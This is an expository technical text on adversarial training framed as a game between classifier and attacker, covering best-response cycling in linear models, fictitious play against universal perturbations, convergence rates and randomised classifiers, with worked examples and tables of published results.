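One natural way to train a robust classifier is to find the worst attack on it, retrain it until it is optimal against that attack, and repeat. The attacker and the classifier each play a best response to the other's latest choice, so the process can only settle at a Nash equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it may never settle, even when the classifier is linear and the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

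### A linear game

In their game an input x is a list of numbers called features, and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes the score w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and predicts the sign of the score. Feature i has mean +mᵢ in the positive class and −mᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The adversary chooses a perturbation d(x, y) for each example, with radius ε in the maximum norm. The classifier minimises the following payoff and the adversary maximises it:

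E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + d(x, y)))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score's margin for the correct label is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. The second term penalises large weights with strength λ.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the size of its mean is at most ε. The adversary can then move the two class means onto each other or past each other.

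The perturbation affects the loss only through y w·d, which is lowest when each coordinate dᵢ equals −yε·sign(wᵢ). This choice depends on the label but not on x, so even an adversary that can perturb each example differently can do no better than add one vector to every positive example and the opposite vector to every negative one. This is in effect the class-wise adversary that Benz and colleagues used for training.

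### One feature that keeps changing sign

Suppose there is a single feature, with mean 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the radius is 0.3. If the weight is positive, the adversary subtracts 0.3 from the positive examples and adds 0.3 to the negative ones, so the class means become −0.2 and 0.2. A high value of the feature now indicates the negative class, and retraining pushes the weight to zero or below. If the weight is negative, the adversary reverses its attack and the positive-class mean becomes 0.4. Retraining then makes the weight positive again.

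We can compute the cycle exactly if every positive example is at 0.1 and every negative one is at −0.1. With λ = 0.01, the best weight is the smallest one that makes the hinge loss on the current data zero. This weight is 1 divided by the positive-class mean.

| Round | Positive-class mean in training | Retrained weight | Hinge loss in training | Hinge loss under the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
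| 0 (clean data) | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The loss on the current attack is zero in every round of training. But every classifier in the table has a higher worst-case loss than a weight of zero, which would guarantee a loss of 1 under any attack. The classifiers with weight −5 even mislabel all the unperturbed examples.

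### When training fails to converge

Balcan and colleagues proved that if a non-robust feature has a nonzero weight in one round, it has either zero weight or a weight of the opposite sign in the next. This holds for any number of features and any distributions that meet their assumptions.

The proof concerns a feature whose mean in the positive class is negative after the attack. Suppose retraining still gives this feature a positive weight. Because the hinge loss is convex and the features are independent, replacing the feature by its class mean can't raise the expected loss. That mean pushes the score towards the wrong label, so setting the weight to zero can't raise the loss either, and it lowers the penalty. The positive weight therefore wasn't optimal.

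It follows that the squared distance between successive weight vectors is at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features. This doesn't yet rule out convergence, because those weights might shrink to zero over time. Balcan and colleagues exclude that possibility for data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The weak features have positive means below ε/2, and many of them together can predict the label better than the reliable feature does. Let M² be the sum of the squared means of the weak features and σ an upper limit, of at least 1, on every feature's standard deviation. Training does not converge if

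p < 1 − ½(σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − ½σ√(2/λ)

The condition requires many weak features and a large λ. For example, with 100,000 weak features of mean 0.1, σ = 1, λ = 200 and a radius of 0.3, it holds for any p below about 0.88.

The theorem barely constrains the size of the swings. Its proof shows that the weak features always hold at least a minimum share of the squared weight, but in this example that minimum is only about 0.003%. The true share may be far larger, as it was in the experiments below.

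### The equilibrium that training misses

The game nevertheless has a pure Nash equilibrium. The adversary attacks each robust feature at full strength, but shifts each non-robust feature only far enough to bring both class means to 0. In the one-feature example, this takes a shift of 0.1, and the adversary is allowed up to 0.3. A linear classifier then gains nothing from using the feature, and the penalty makes zero the only optimal weight. The adversary has no reason to change its attack either, because perturbing a feature with zero weight does not affect the score.

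A stronger attack would upset this balance. Moving the positive-class mean to −0.2 does more damage to a classifier with a positive weight, but it also makes the feature informative again, because lower values now indicate the positive class.

The equilibrium also depends on how the adversary chooses among equally good attacks. When the weight is zero, all perturbations of the feature are equally good, and the formula −yε·sign(w) gives a perturbation of zero. Training started from the equilibrium classifier would therefore use clean data in the next round, move the weight to 10 and enter the cycle in the table.

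There may be several equilibria, but all of them have the same classifier. Suppose (u, d) and (v, e) are both equilibria, where u and v are weights and d and e are attacks. Writing L for the payoff including the penalty, the definition of equilibrium gives

L(u, e) ≤ L(u, d) ≤ L(v, d) ≤ L(v, e) ≤ L(u, e)

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and u and v do equally well against the attack d. The penalty makes the payoff strictly convex in the weights, so only one set of weights can be optimal against d. Therefore u = v. The attacks d and e may still differ, for instance on examples so far from the decision boundary that no permitted perturbation causes any loss.

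### Putting the adversary's response into the loss

Since the worst attack has a formula, the developer can substitute it into the payoff before minimising. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training:

min_w E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the one-feature example, the worst-case hinge loss near w = 0 is 1 + 0.2w for positive weights and 1 + 0.4|w| for negative ones, so it is lowest at w = 0. Retraining on a fixed attack misses this minimum. If the attack was chosen for a positive weight, the training loss is 1 + 0.2w on both sides of zero and keeps falling until w reaches −5. The worst-case loss rises once w drops below zero, because the adversary would change its attack there.

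Optimal adversarial training solves the classifier-first game, while the equilibrium belongs to the simultaneous game. Both give the same classifier, and the reason applies to any game with a saddle point (w*, d*):

min_w max_d L(w, d) ≤ max_d L(w*, d) = L(w*, d*) = min_w L(w, d*) ≤ max_d min_w L(w, d)

The max-min value can never exceed the min-max value, so the two are equal and w* solves the classifier-first game. In the linear game, the penalty makes that solution unique, so it makes no difference whether the classifier commits first or both players choose at once. The training procedure fails because each player responds in full to the other's last choice.

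Hamm and Mehra (2017) warned in *Machine vs Machine* that alternating between minimisation and maximisation may not lead to the min-max solution unless that solution is a saddle point. The linear game shows that even a saddle point does not guarantee convergence when each step is a full best response. Best responses also cycle in the earlier shift example at radius 1.5, which has no pure equilibrium, so cycling alone does not show whether one exists.

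### One shift for both classes

A truly universal adversary has to add the same vector to both classes, which changes the result. With the same two points at 0.1 and −0.1, radius 0.3 and λ = 0.01, a shift that moves one point towards the wrong side of zero moves the other farther onto its correct side. If the classifier's weight is 2.5, every permitted shift gives an average hinge loss of 0.75, because it raises the loss on one point by as much as it lowers the loss on the other. A weight of 2.5 is also the best response to a shift of +0.3 and to a shift of −0.3. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium in which the classifier uses the supposedly non-robust feature and has a lower loss than the 1 it would get by ignoring that feature.

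Cycling returns if the classifier also has a bias, a constant that it adds to the score. Against a shift of +0.3, the best response is a weight of 10 and a bias of −3, which cancels the shift. The adversary then switches to −0.3, the classifier changes its bias to +3, and the cycle repeats. The instability comes from the classifier's ability to cancel a known universal shift, whereas in Balcan and colleagues' game it comes from weak features whose relationship to the label the attack can reverse.

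### Experiments with linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues compared repeated best responses with optimal adversarial training on artificial data and on handwritten digits. The artificial data had one reliable feature that was correct 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The perturbation radius was 0.02. They trained on 10,000 examples for 50 rounds and tested on 1,000.

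| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated responses | 100% | 0% |
| Optimal adversarial training | 70% | 70% |

These robustness figures are exact for the test examples because the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary has a simple formula. The weights also kept fluctuating under repeated responses but were steadier under optimal adversarial training. The second classifier relied almost entirely on the reliable feature, which explains why its accuracy was 70% with and without an attack.

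Clean accuracy can be 100% even though the weights keep changing sign, probably because the features do not all flip in the same round. An attack moves the positive-class mean of a weak feature to 0.03 if the feature's weight is negative and to −0.01 if it is positive, so retraining should give larger weights to the features that are turning positive. Consistent with this, Balcan and colleagues found larger positive weights than negative ones after round 50.

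The non-convergence theorem does not cover this experiment. With these settings M is about 0.45, so the term ½σ/M is more than 1 and no p satisfies the theorem's condition. The experiment does not meet the tighter version in the paper's appendix either. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment suggests that cycling occurs in more cases than the theorem covers.

The second experiment used images of handwritten 0s and 1s from the standard MNIST collection, with 8,000 for training and 1,500 for testing. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so the independence assumption doesn't hold. In each round the program computed the attack and then approximated a best response with five gradient steps on the weights. At a radius of 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, the weights changed by about 0.3 per round under repeated responses, almost three times as much as under optimal adversarial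 training. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% for repeated responses and 80% for optimal adversarial training. At radius 96 it was 0% and about 50%, and at radius 128 both classifiers failed completely.

With one gradient step per round, repeated responses and optimal adversarial training produced about equally robust classifiers. With two steps, the robust accuracy of repeated responses fell by 10 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 20, while optimal adversarial training improved slightly with more steps.

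Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result that Balcan and colleagues describe as surprising. If the program computes a new attack before every gradient step, the two methods make the same update. They differ only when one method uses the same attack for more than one step, because the attack is outdated from the second step onwards.

### Why small steps behave better

In the one-feature example, the size of the swings depends on the amount of retraining. Suppose the program takes k gradient steps of size s on the weight before it recomputes the attack, and ignore the small penalty. A positive weight falls by 0.2s per step and a negative one rises by 0.4s. Once the weight is near zero, it stays between −0.2sk and 0.4sk. With s = 0.1 and k = 1, it stays between −0.02 and 0.04, whereas with full retraining it swings between −5 and 2.5. If the step size shrinks suitably over time, the weight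 converges to zero.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar contrast for linear classifiers when each example gets its own perturbation, of Euclidean length at most α. It assumes that some classifier has a margin γ larger than α, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. In each round, full retraining may return any classifier that correctly separates the original examples and all the attacked examples so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the number of features. Keeping the old attacks does not prevent this, because in many dimensions a classifier can still have a small margin in new directions.

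Taking one gradient step per fresh attack avoids the problem. For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss then falls at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, and that the number of steps needed for a margin of α grows only polynomially in 1/(γ − α). They also showed that a simpler rule, which updates only on examples with a margin of at most α, makes at most ((1 + α)/(γ − α))² updates when no input is longer than 1. This limit is nine updates when γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These guarantees use the fact that a linear classifier's worst-case loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of a deep network.

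### Deep networks

Hamm and Mehra retrained convolutional networks on MNIST for 80 rounds. In each round, they attacked the current network with one signed gradient step per image, then retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. The table gives error rates at an attack radius of about 38 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The last row is for a network trained with a fresh attack before every gradient step.

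| Network | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | Attack from round 80 | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.3% | 56.6% | 8.7% | 98.3% |
| 1 round | 1.5% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| 2 rounds | 84.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 76.4% |
| 80 rounds | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Fresh attack at every step | 13.0% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rounds look like the linear cycle. Each network resists the attack it just trained on but fails against the next one, and the second network has largely lost resistance to the first attack. But after 80 rounds the network also resists a fresh attack fairly well, so the process doesn't just repeat itself. In the table, training with small steps gave a lower worst-case error, 13.0% compared with 35.2%.

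On CIFAR-10, the outcome depended on the radius. At the smallest radius tested, the error under a fresh attack rose from 53.3% after one round to 58.8% after 40. At the largest radius, it fell from 53.3% to 33.8%.

All of these figures come from a weak attack. When Hamm and Mehra trained a separate network to produce perturbations, the MNIST classifier from round 80 misclassified 88.7% of images at the radius in the table. The apparent progress over 80 rounds may therefore hold only against single-step attacks.

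Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, argue that the linear results are hard to transfer to deep networks, whose features depend on one another and whose worst attacks have no formula. They propose another cause of cycling, a conflict between training batches. If the network represents two examples similarly but they have different labels, a step that improves its output on one can worsen it on the other, and attacked images are especially likely to resemble another class. This explains why training might be noisy, but conflicting examples do not by themselves produce a cycle, since gradient descent on their combined loss can converge to a compromise. Their CIFAR-10 results show little sign of large swings late in training, since the final network was also the best one for seven of the nine earlier methods they compared.

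In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) warns that optimising the agent too long against a fixed adversary leads to forgetting and oscillation, and that switching between training the agent and the adversary very often can also make training less stable, because each player's opponent keeps changing. Developers usually give the adversary more update steps than the agent.

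Universal adversarial training resembles the one-step procedure, which avoids the large swings in the linear game, but it only approximates the best-response perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' retraining on a fixed pool of perturbations is closer to full retraining. The non-convergence theorem therefore gives more reason to avoid long retraining on stored perturbations than to avoid the short alternating steps that most developers use.

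## Fictitious play: training as a simultaneous game

Retraining against only the latest attack can make the two players cycle. In fictitious play, each player instead chooses a best response in every round to all of the opponent's past choices, weighted equally. George Brown devised the procedure in 1949 as a way for a computer to solve zero-sum games, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it solves them when each player has finitely many actions. Pérolat and colleagues adapted it to universal perturbations.

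### Which quantity converges

Suppose the classifier has played the weights w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ and the adversary the perturbations d₀, …, dₙ₋₁. In round n they choose as follows:

wₙ minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(w, dᵢ)

dₙ maximises (1/n) Σᵢ L(wᵢ, d)

Neither player sees the other's choice for the current round, so each round is a simultaneous game.

Robinson's theorem concerns the frequencies of past choices. If each player draws at random from its own history, the resulting pair of mixed strategies approaches the set of Nash equilibria. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, cite an extension by Danskin (a different result from his theorem on the slope of the worst-case loss) to games with infinitely many actions. If the payoff is continuous and both sets of choices are compact, then from any starting point

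max_d (1/n) Σᵢ L(wᵢ, d) → V  and  min_w (1/n) Σᵢ L(w, dᵢ) → V

where V is the mixed value. The first expression is the worst-case expected loss of a classifier that draws one of its past networks at random for each prediction. A neural network with bounded weights meets the conditions of the theorem, and so does a universal adversary with a fixed radius. The theorem also assumes that every best response is a global optimum, which no training program can guarantee for a deep network.

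The players' latest choices need not converge. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with the payoff xy, where one player picks x and the other picks y, both between −10 and 10. Under fictitious play, both players keep switching between 10 and −10 forever, unless they start at exactly 0. But each player's history approaches an even split between the two values, which is an equilibrium strategy.

The guarantee that fictitious play converges depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

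### Fictitious play on the shift example

In the shift example at radius 1.5, let the classifier choose among the thresholds −0.6, 0 and 0.6, and the adversary among the shifts −1.5, 0 and 1.5. With these short lists, the mixed value is still 1/4 and Robinson's theorem applies. The threshold 0.6 fails only against the shift −1.5, −0.6 fails only against 1.5, and 0 fails against both. Both players start at 0, meaning an ordinary classifier and clean data. A player with several equally good choices takes the largest number.

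| Round | Threshold | Shift | Error in this round | Worst-case error of a random draw from all thresholds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 7 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
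| 9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

In round 2 the adversary has seen the thresholds 0 and 0.6, and the shift −1.5 defeats both. The classifier changes its threshold only in round 4, when −1.5 has appeared twice and 1.5 once. By then the adversary has recorded a long run of 0.6, so it keeps playing −1.5 until round 7.

The players never stop switching, but they switch less and less often. The classifier holds its threshold for 3 rounds, then for 7, 11 and 15. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar pattern in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with runs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 identical moves. Each run is longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of the rounds played so far, so the frequencies settle.

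Every threshold in the table, including the latest, has a worst-case error of 1/2 on its own. Drawing one of them at random lowers the worst-case error to 0.36 after round 10 and 0.26 after round 990, close to the mixed value of 0.25. Averaging the thresholds instead would not work, because the average of 0.6 and −0.6 is 0, which fails against both extreme shifts.

### The speed of convergence

As the number of rounds grew by a factor of 99, from 10 to 990, the excess over the mixed value shrank by a factor of 10, a rate of 1/√t after t rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game.

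*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved the conjecture, but its example works only if each tie is broken in an unhelpful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that the conjecture was probably true for a more precisely specified procedure. Wang then constructed a game with ten actions per player in which ties occur only in the first step and the players' total gain from deviating shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

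Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that fictitious play can converge even more slowly. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first step. Their proof is computer-checked. With k = 4, each player has 20 actions, and reducing the gain tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

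These games are artificial, and fictitious play may work much better in a game between a real network and its adversary. But a developer can run only a few dozen rounds of training, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the players will be near equilibrium by then.

### The exact method for universal perturbations

Pérolat and colleagues call the adversary the "conman". Training starts with a classifier f₀ and the original dataset D₀. The exact version of their method would then repeat two steps:

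1. The adversary finds the perturbation that maximises the average loss over all past classifiers, f₀ to fₙ₋₁. Adding it to every training image gives a new dataset, Dₙ.
2. The classifier trains a new network, fₙ, that minimises the average loss over all past datasets, D₀ to Dₙ₋₁.

At the end, the method would return a random choice among all the stored classifiers, each with equal probability.

The adversary's history takes little space, because each perturbed dataset can be rebuilt by adding one stored perturbation to every original image. The classifier's history takes much more. Every past network would have to stay in memory, both to compute the next attack and to make predictions after training, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

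### One network trained on a weighted history

To avoid storing the networks, Pérolat and colleagues train a single network to replace the random choice among them. They reason that each past classifier fᵢ minimises a known loss Lᵢ, which is its average loss over the datasets available in round i, so they train the single network to minimise the average of L₀ to Lₙ.

After three rounds, the shares of each dataset in the losses are as follows:

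| Loss | Original data | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| L₃ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average of the four | 17/24 (71%) | 5/24 (21%) | 2/24 (8%) |

The early datasets get the most weight because they appear in more of the losses. The exact method would weight the three datasets equally when training the newest classifier.

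In general, the original data receive a share of (1 + Hₙ)/(n + 1) and the perturbation from round j receives (Hₙ − Hⱼ)/(n + 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The newest perturbation in the training set, from round n − 1, receives only 1/(n(n + 1)).

| Round | Original data | Newest perturbation | Share of each dataset under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.9% | 10% |
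| 45 | 12% | 0.05% | 2.2% |

Round 45 is a realistic point to judge the method, because the learning rate in the CIFAR experiments drops for the last time after 450,000 training steps, or 45 rounds of 10,000 steps each.

The large share of clean images should help to preserve clean accuracy, especially early in training, but it also makes the classifier slow to respond to new attacks. In round 45, only about one training image in 2,000 contains the newest perturbation. A perturbation found in round 10 doesn't reach its largest share, 3.4%, until about round 29. If the network's weaknesses change faster than that, much of the training uses perturbations that no longer do any harm. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) raise the related concern that the model may overfit a slowly changing set of perturbations.

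The training program departs from fictitious play in two other ways. First, each round trains the classifier from its current weights for a fixed number of gradient steps, so it may not reach its best response. Second, while the classifier trains on past perturbations, the adversary attacks only the current network, which is supposed to represent all past classifiers but in practice doesn't.

### What a single network loses

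The convergence theorems apply to a random choice among the networks that minimise each loss. They bound its expected loss under any perturbation, including ones the adversary has never played. They don't cover a single network that minimises the average of those losses, because training one network on the history only lowers its average loss on the perturbations in that history.

The shift example shows the difference. Suppose the history contains 1.5 and −1.5 equally often. A single threshold trained on this history can achieve an average error of 1/4 at best, which equals the mixed value, so training appears to have succeeded. But in the next round the attacker can always use the shift that defeats this threshold, which raises the error to 1/2. More rounds or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because no deterministic classifier has a lower worst-case error in this game.

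With cross-entropy loss, a deterministic classifier could keep the guarantee by averaging the probabilities that all the stored networks assign to each label. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probability, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the networks' losses. This would still require storing and running every network, which Pérolat and colleagues wanted to avoid.

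Reinforcement learning offers a different compromise, neural fictitious self-play, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes. The adversary has two networks. One learns a best response, and the other learns to imitate the first's past actions. During training, the adversary plays a random mixture of the two. The second network outputs action probabilities, so it can represent a mixed strategy. Pérolat and colleagues' network learns from the correct labels instead of from the outputs of earlier classifiers, and has no comparable way to preserve the variety of those classifiers.

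Taken literally, the min-max goal that Pérolat and colleagues state is the classifier-first game, whose value may be higher than the mixed value that fictitious play approaches. That game arguably better describes what the algorithm returns, which is a single fixed network that an attacker can inspect. But fictitious play isn't guaranteed to solve it unless the two values are equal, and even then the single network would have to perform as well as a random choice among networks.

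### Experiments

Pérolat and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with per-instance adversarial training, which gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. They used the maximum norm throughout.

| Dataset | Network | Radius | Training steps per round | Steps to find each perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-style | 16 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-style | 8 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
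| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 24 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

After each round, they computed a new universal perturbation for the current network and measured its accuracy on 10,000 random images with that perturbation added. The network hadn't yet trained on this perturbation, so the test measures more than resistance to old attacks. But the attack was a single gradient search, and a stronger one might have lowered the accuracy further.

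The paper plots its results without tabulating them, so only the rankings are certain. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy, followed by fictitious play and then per-instance training. Fictitious play was the most accurate under universal attack, and the other two methods offered little protection. On CIFAR-100, where the radius was half as large, fictitious play was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

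The poor result for per-instance training on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with later work. Mummadi and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with equal weight on clean and per-instance attacked images, at a training radius of 8. A universal perturbation needed a radius of 42 to cause 75% error on that network, compared with 15 on an undefended one. Per-instance training can therefore probably give some protection at radius 16, although these figures don't include the accuracy there. Pérolat and colleagues' baseline probably failed partly because of its settings.

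A second set of experiments used adversarial patches, which cover part of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly and can contain any colours. The program pasted a circular patch at a random position and angle. The patch's diameter was 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100, covering roughly 13% of the image, and 0.5 times on ImageNet, covering roughly 20%. To find an effective patch, the program took gradient steps on the average loss over random placements.

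Classifiers trained with fictitious play were more accurate under patch attacks than ordinarily trained ones on both datasets, but slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. Pérolat and colleagues knew of no earlier defence against patches, so they compared fictitious play only with ordinary training. Their patch adversary's objective includes a term that rewards predictions of one fixed class, such as "toaster". With that term, the two players' goals are no longer exactly opposite, so the convergence theorems for zero-sum games don't strictly apply.

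### Is direct training feasible?

Adversarial training with universal instead of per-instance perturbations would have been an obvious additional baseline. Pérolat and colleagues rejected it as unfeasible, arguing that a universal perturbation takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a per-instance one and that adversarial training would need a new universal perturbation for every batch.

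In their experiments, each CIFAR perturbation took 20,000 gradient steps on batches of 100 images, or 2 million image evaluations. Computing one before every weight update would multiply the computation needed for training by several thousand. In each round of fictitious play, the program computes one perturbation and trains the network on 2.56 million images (10,000 batches of 256), so the attack takes somewhat less computation than the training.

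Shafahi and colleagues' Algorithm 3 keeps improving one stored perturbation instead of computing a new one for every batch. They showed that a good classifier doesn't require solving the adversary's problem from scratch for every batch, which refutes the claim that direct training is unfeasible. Solving it that way still takes too much computation, so the estimate behind the claim holds.

Shafahi and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier method, by Pérolat and colleagues. They say it is slow because it generates a universal perturbation after each gradient step on the weights. The published algorithm takes 5,000 to 10,000 steps between perturbations. Its actual weakness is that the classifier trains for a long time on perturbations that may be out of date.

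### Later comparisons

Mummadi and colleagues compared a version of fictitious play with their own shared adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Against their gradient-based attack, both per-instance and shared training gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness than fictitious play. Against the older attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at radius 20, shared training with groups of 64 images again did better. Fictitious play took 3,840 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set), about 20 times as long as the 189 seconds for shared training.

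Unlike the original, the version Mummadi and colleagues tested used the slower, older algorithm to compute perturbations, and during training it drew uniformly from all the perturbations found so far instead of favouring the early ones. It also computed a new perturbation in every epoch, whereas one round with the original settings lasts 10,000 batches, or about 51 epochs. Their time per epoch is therefore much longer than the original method's would be. Their robustness results are more informative, because they show a trade-off similar to the one in the original paper's CIFAR-10 curves.

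Metzen and colleagues tested the value of a large, varied set of perturbations, though they did not run fictitious play. Their method keeps a pool of 1,000 perturbations, each aimed at a particular class. For each training image, it draws five from the pool, picks the most damaging one and improves it with five gradient steps. Unlike fictitious play, which never revises an old perturbation, the method then moves the stored copy a quarter of the way towards the improved version, so the pool changes with the classifier.

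The experiments used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, with a radius of 20. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under four kinds of attack, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fresh attacks from random starts | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% |
| Per-instance | 48% | 33% | 21% |
| UAT | 46% | 23% | 17% |
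| Pool of 1,000 | 48% | 42% | 39% |

The lowest result for UAT came from an attack that started from perturbations found in earlier epochs. Some of these were evidently still harmful even though a new search no longer found them. This supports the idea behind fictitious play that a classifier should keep training on earlier perturbations as well as the current one.

The table probably understates UAT's performance. Metzen and colleagues ran it with a step size of about one eighth of the radius, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had found a full-radius step most effective. The pool method also benefits from extra gradient steps and from choosing the worst of five candidates. In a related experiment with patches, the full pool method reached 53%, compared with 9% for UAT. The pool method reached 45% with one gradient step, 48% without the choice among five, and 23% when the pool started from random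 noise instead of pieces of real images. Variety in the starting perturbations therefore seems to matter more than the extra computation.

There appears to be no published experiment that tests fictitious play and UAT against the same attack. The figures in the two original papers are not comparable either:

| | Fictitious play | UAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 radius | 16 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 network | VGG-style | Wide residual network |
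| CIFAR-10 training | Batches of 256, last learning-rate cut at step 450,000 | Batches of 128, 80,000 steps |
| ImageNet radius | 24 | 10 |
| ImageNet networks | ResNet-50 | AlexNet, ResNet-101 |
| Images in training | Clean and perturbed | All perturbed |
| Form of results | Curves | Exact accuracies |

The closest match is CIFAR-100 at radius 8. Classifiers trained with fictitious play and with Benz and colleagues' version of UAT were both nearly as accurate under attack as on clean images, but the two tests used different networks and attacks.

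## Randomised classifiers and equilibrium in the simultaneous game

The convergence guarantee of fictitious play applies to a classifier that stores its past networks and draws one at random for each prediction. In the shift example, drawing at random this way lowers the worst-case error from 1/2 to 1/4. Most research on randomised classifiers is about per-instance attacks, and some of its conclusions change when the perturbation is universal.

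### An adversary who pays for each attack

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a two-class game in which the adversary can move each input by up to ε. The classifier labels each input by the sign of a score, which can be any continuous function of the input. The payoff is the error rate minus a penalty on the adversary. This penalty, which represents limited resources or the risk of detection, is λ times either the share of inputs the adversary moves or the average distance it moves them, with λ between 0 and 1.

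They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. To see why, suppose positive examples are normally distributed with mean 1 and negative examples with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1. The classes are equally frequent, the classifier uses a threshold of 0, and ε = 0.5.

Without a penalty, the adversary can shift every positive example left by 0.5 and every negative one right by 0.5. The class means are then 0.5 and −0.5, so 0 is still the best threshold, and no other attack gives it a higher error. This attack and threshold form a pure equilibrium with an error of 30.9%.

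If the adversary is penalised for every input it moves, it moves only those that it can turn into errors. It pushes the positive examples between 0 and 0.5 across the threshold but leaves the negative examples there alone, because the classifier already gets them wrong. After the attack, the strip from 0 to 0.5 contains only negative examples and the strip from −0.5 to 0 only positive ones. The classifier's best response is to swap the labels of the two strips, which cuts the error under this attack from 30.9% to 6.7%. The adversary then has a reason to change its attack, so the players never reach an equilibrium. The general proof uses the same idea and assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the input space.

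The linear game of Balcan and colleagues has a pure equilibrium, but its adversary faces no penalty for shifting features. At that equilibrium, the classifier ignores the non-robust features, and the adversary keeps shifting them even though this has no effect on the score. If shifting carried any penalty, the adversary would stop, the features would become informative again, and the classifier would start to use them.

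Pinot and colleagues prove that after a classifier is retrained against the current attack, a better attack always exists. They conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimal against every attack. But some deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case loss, because the game in which the classifier moves first can have a solution even when the simultaneous game has no pure equilibrium.

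Their second theorem says that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier h₁. Let h₂ be the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. A classifier that plays h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise has a strictly lower worst-case payoff than h₁ alone, provided α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. (This is the version for the penalty on the share of inputs moved.) In the example above, with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the worst-case payoffs are:

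| | Threshold 0 alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary pays the penalty | 27.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversary pays nothing | 30.9% | 31.3% |

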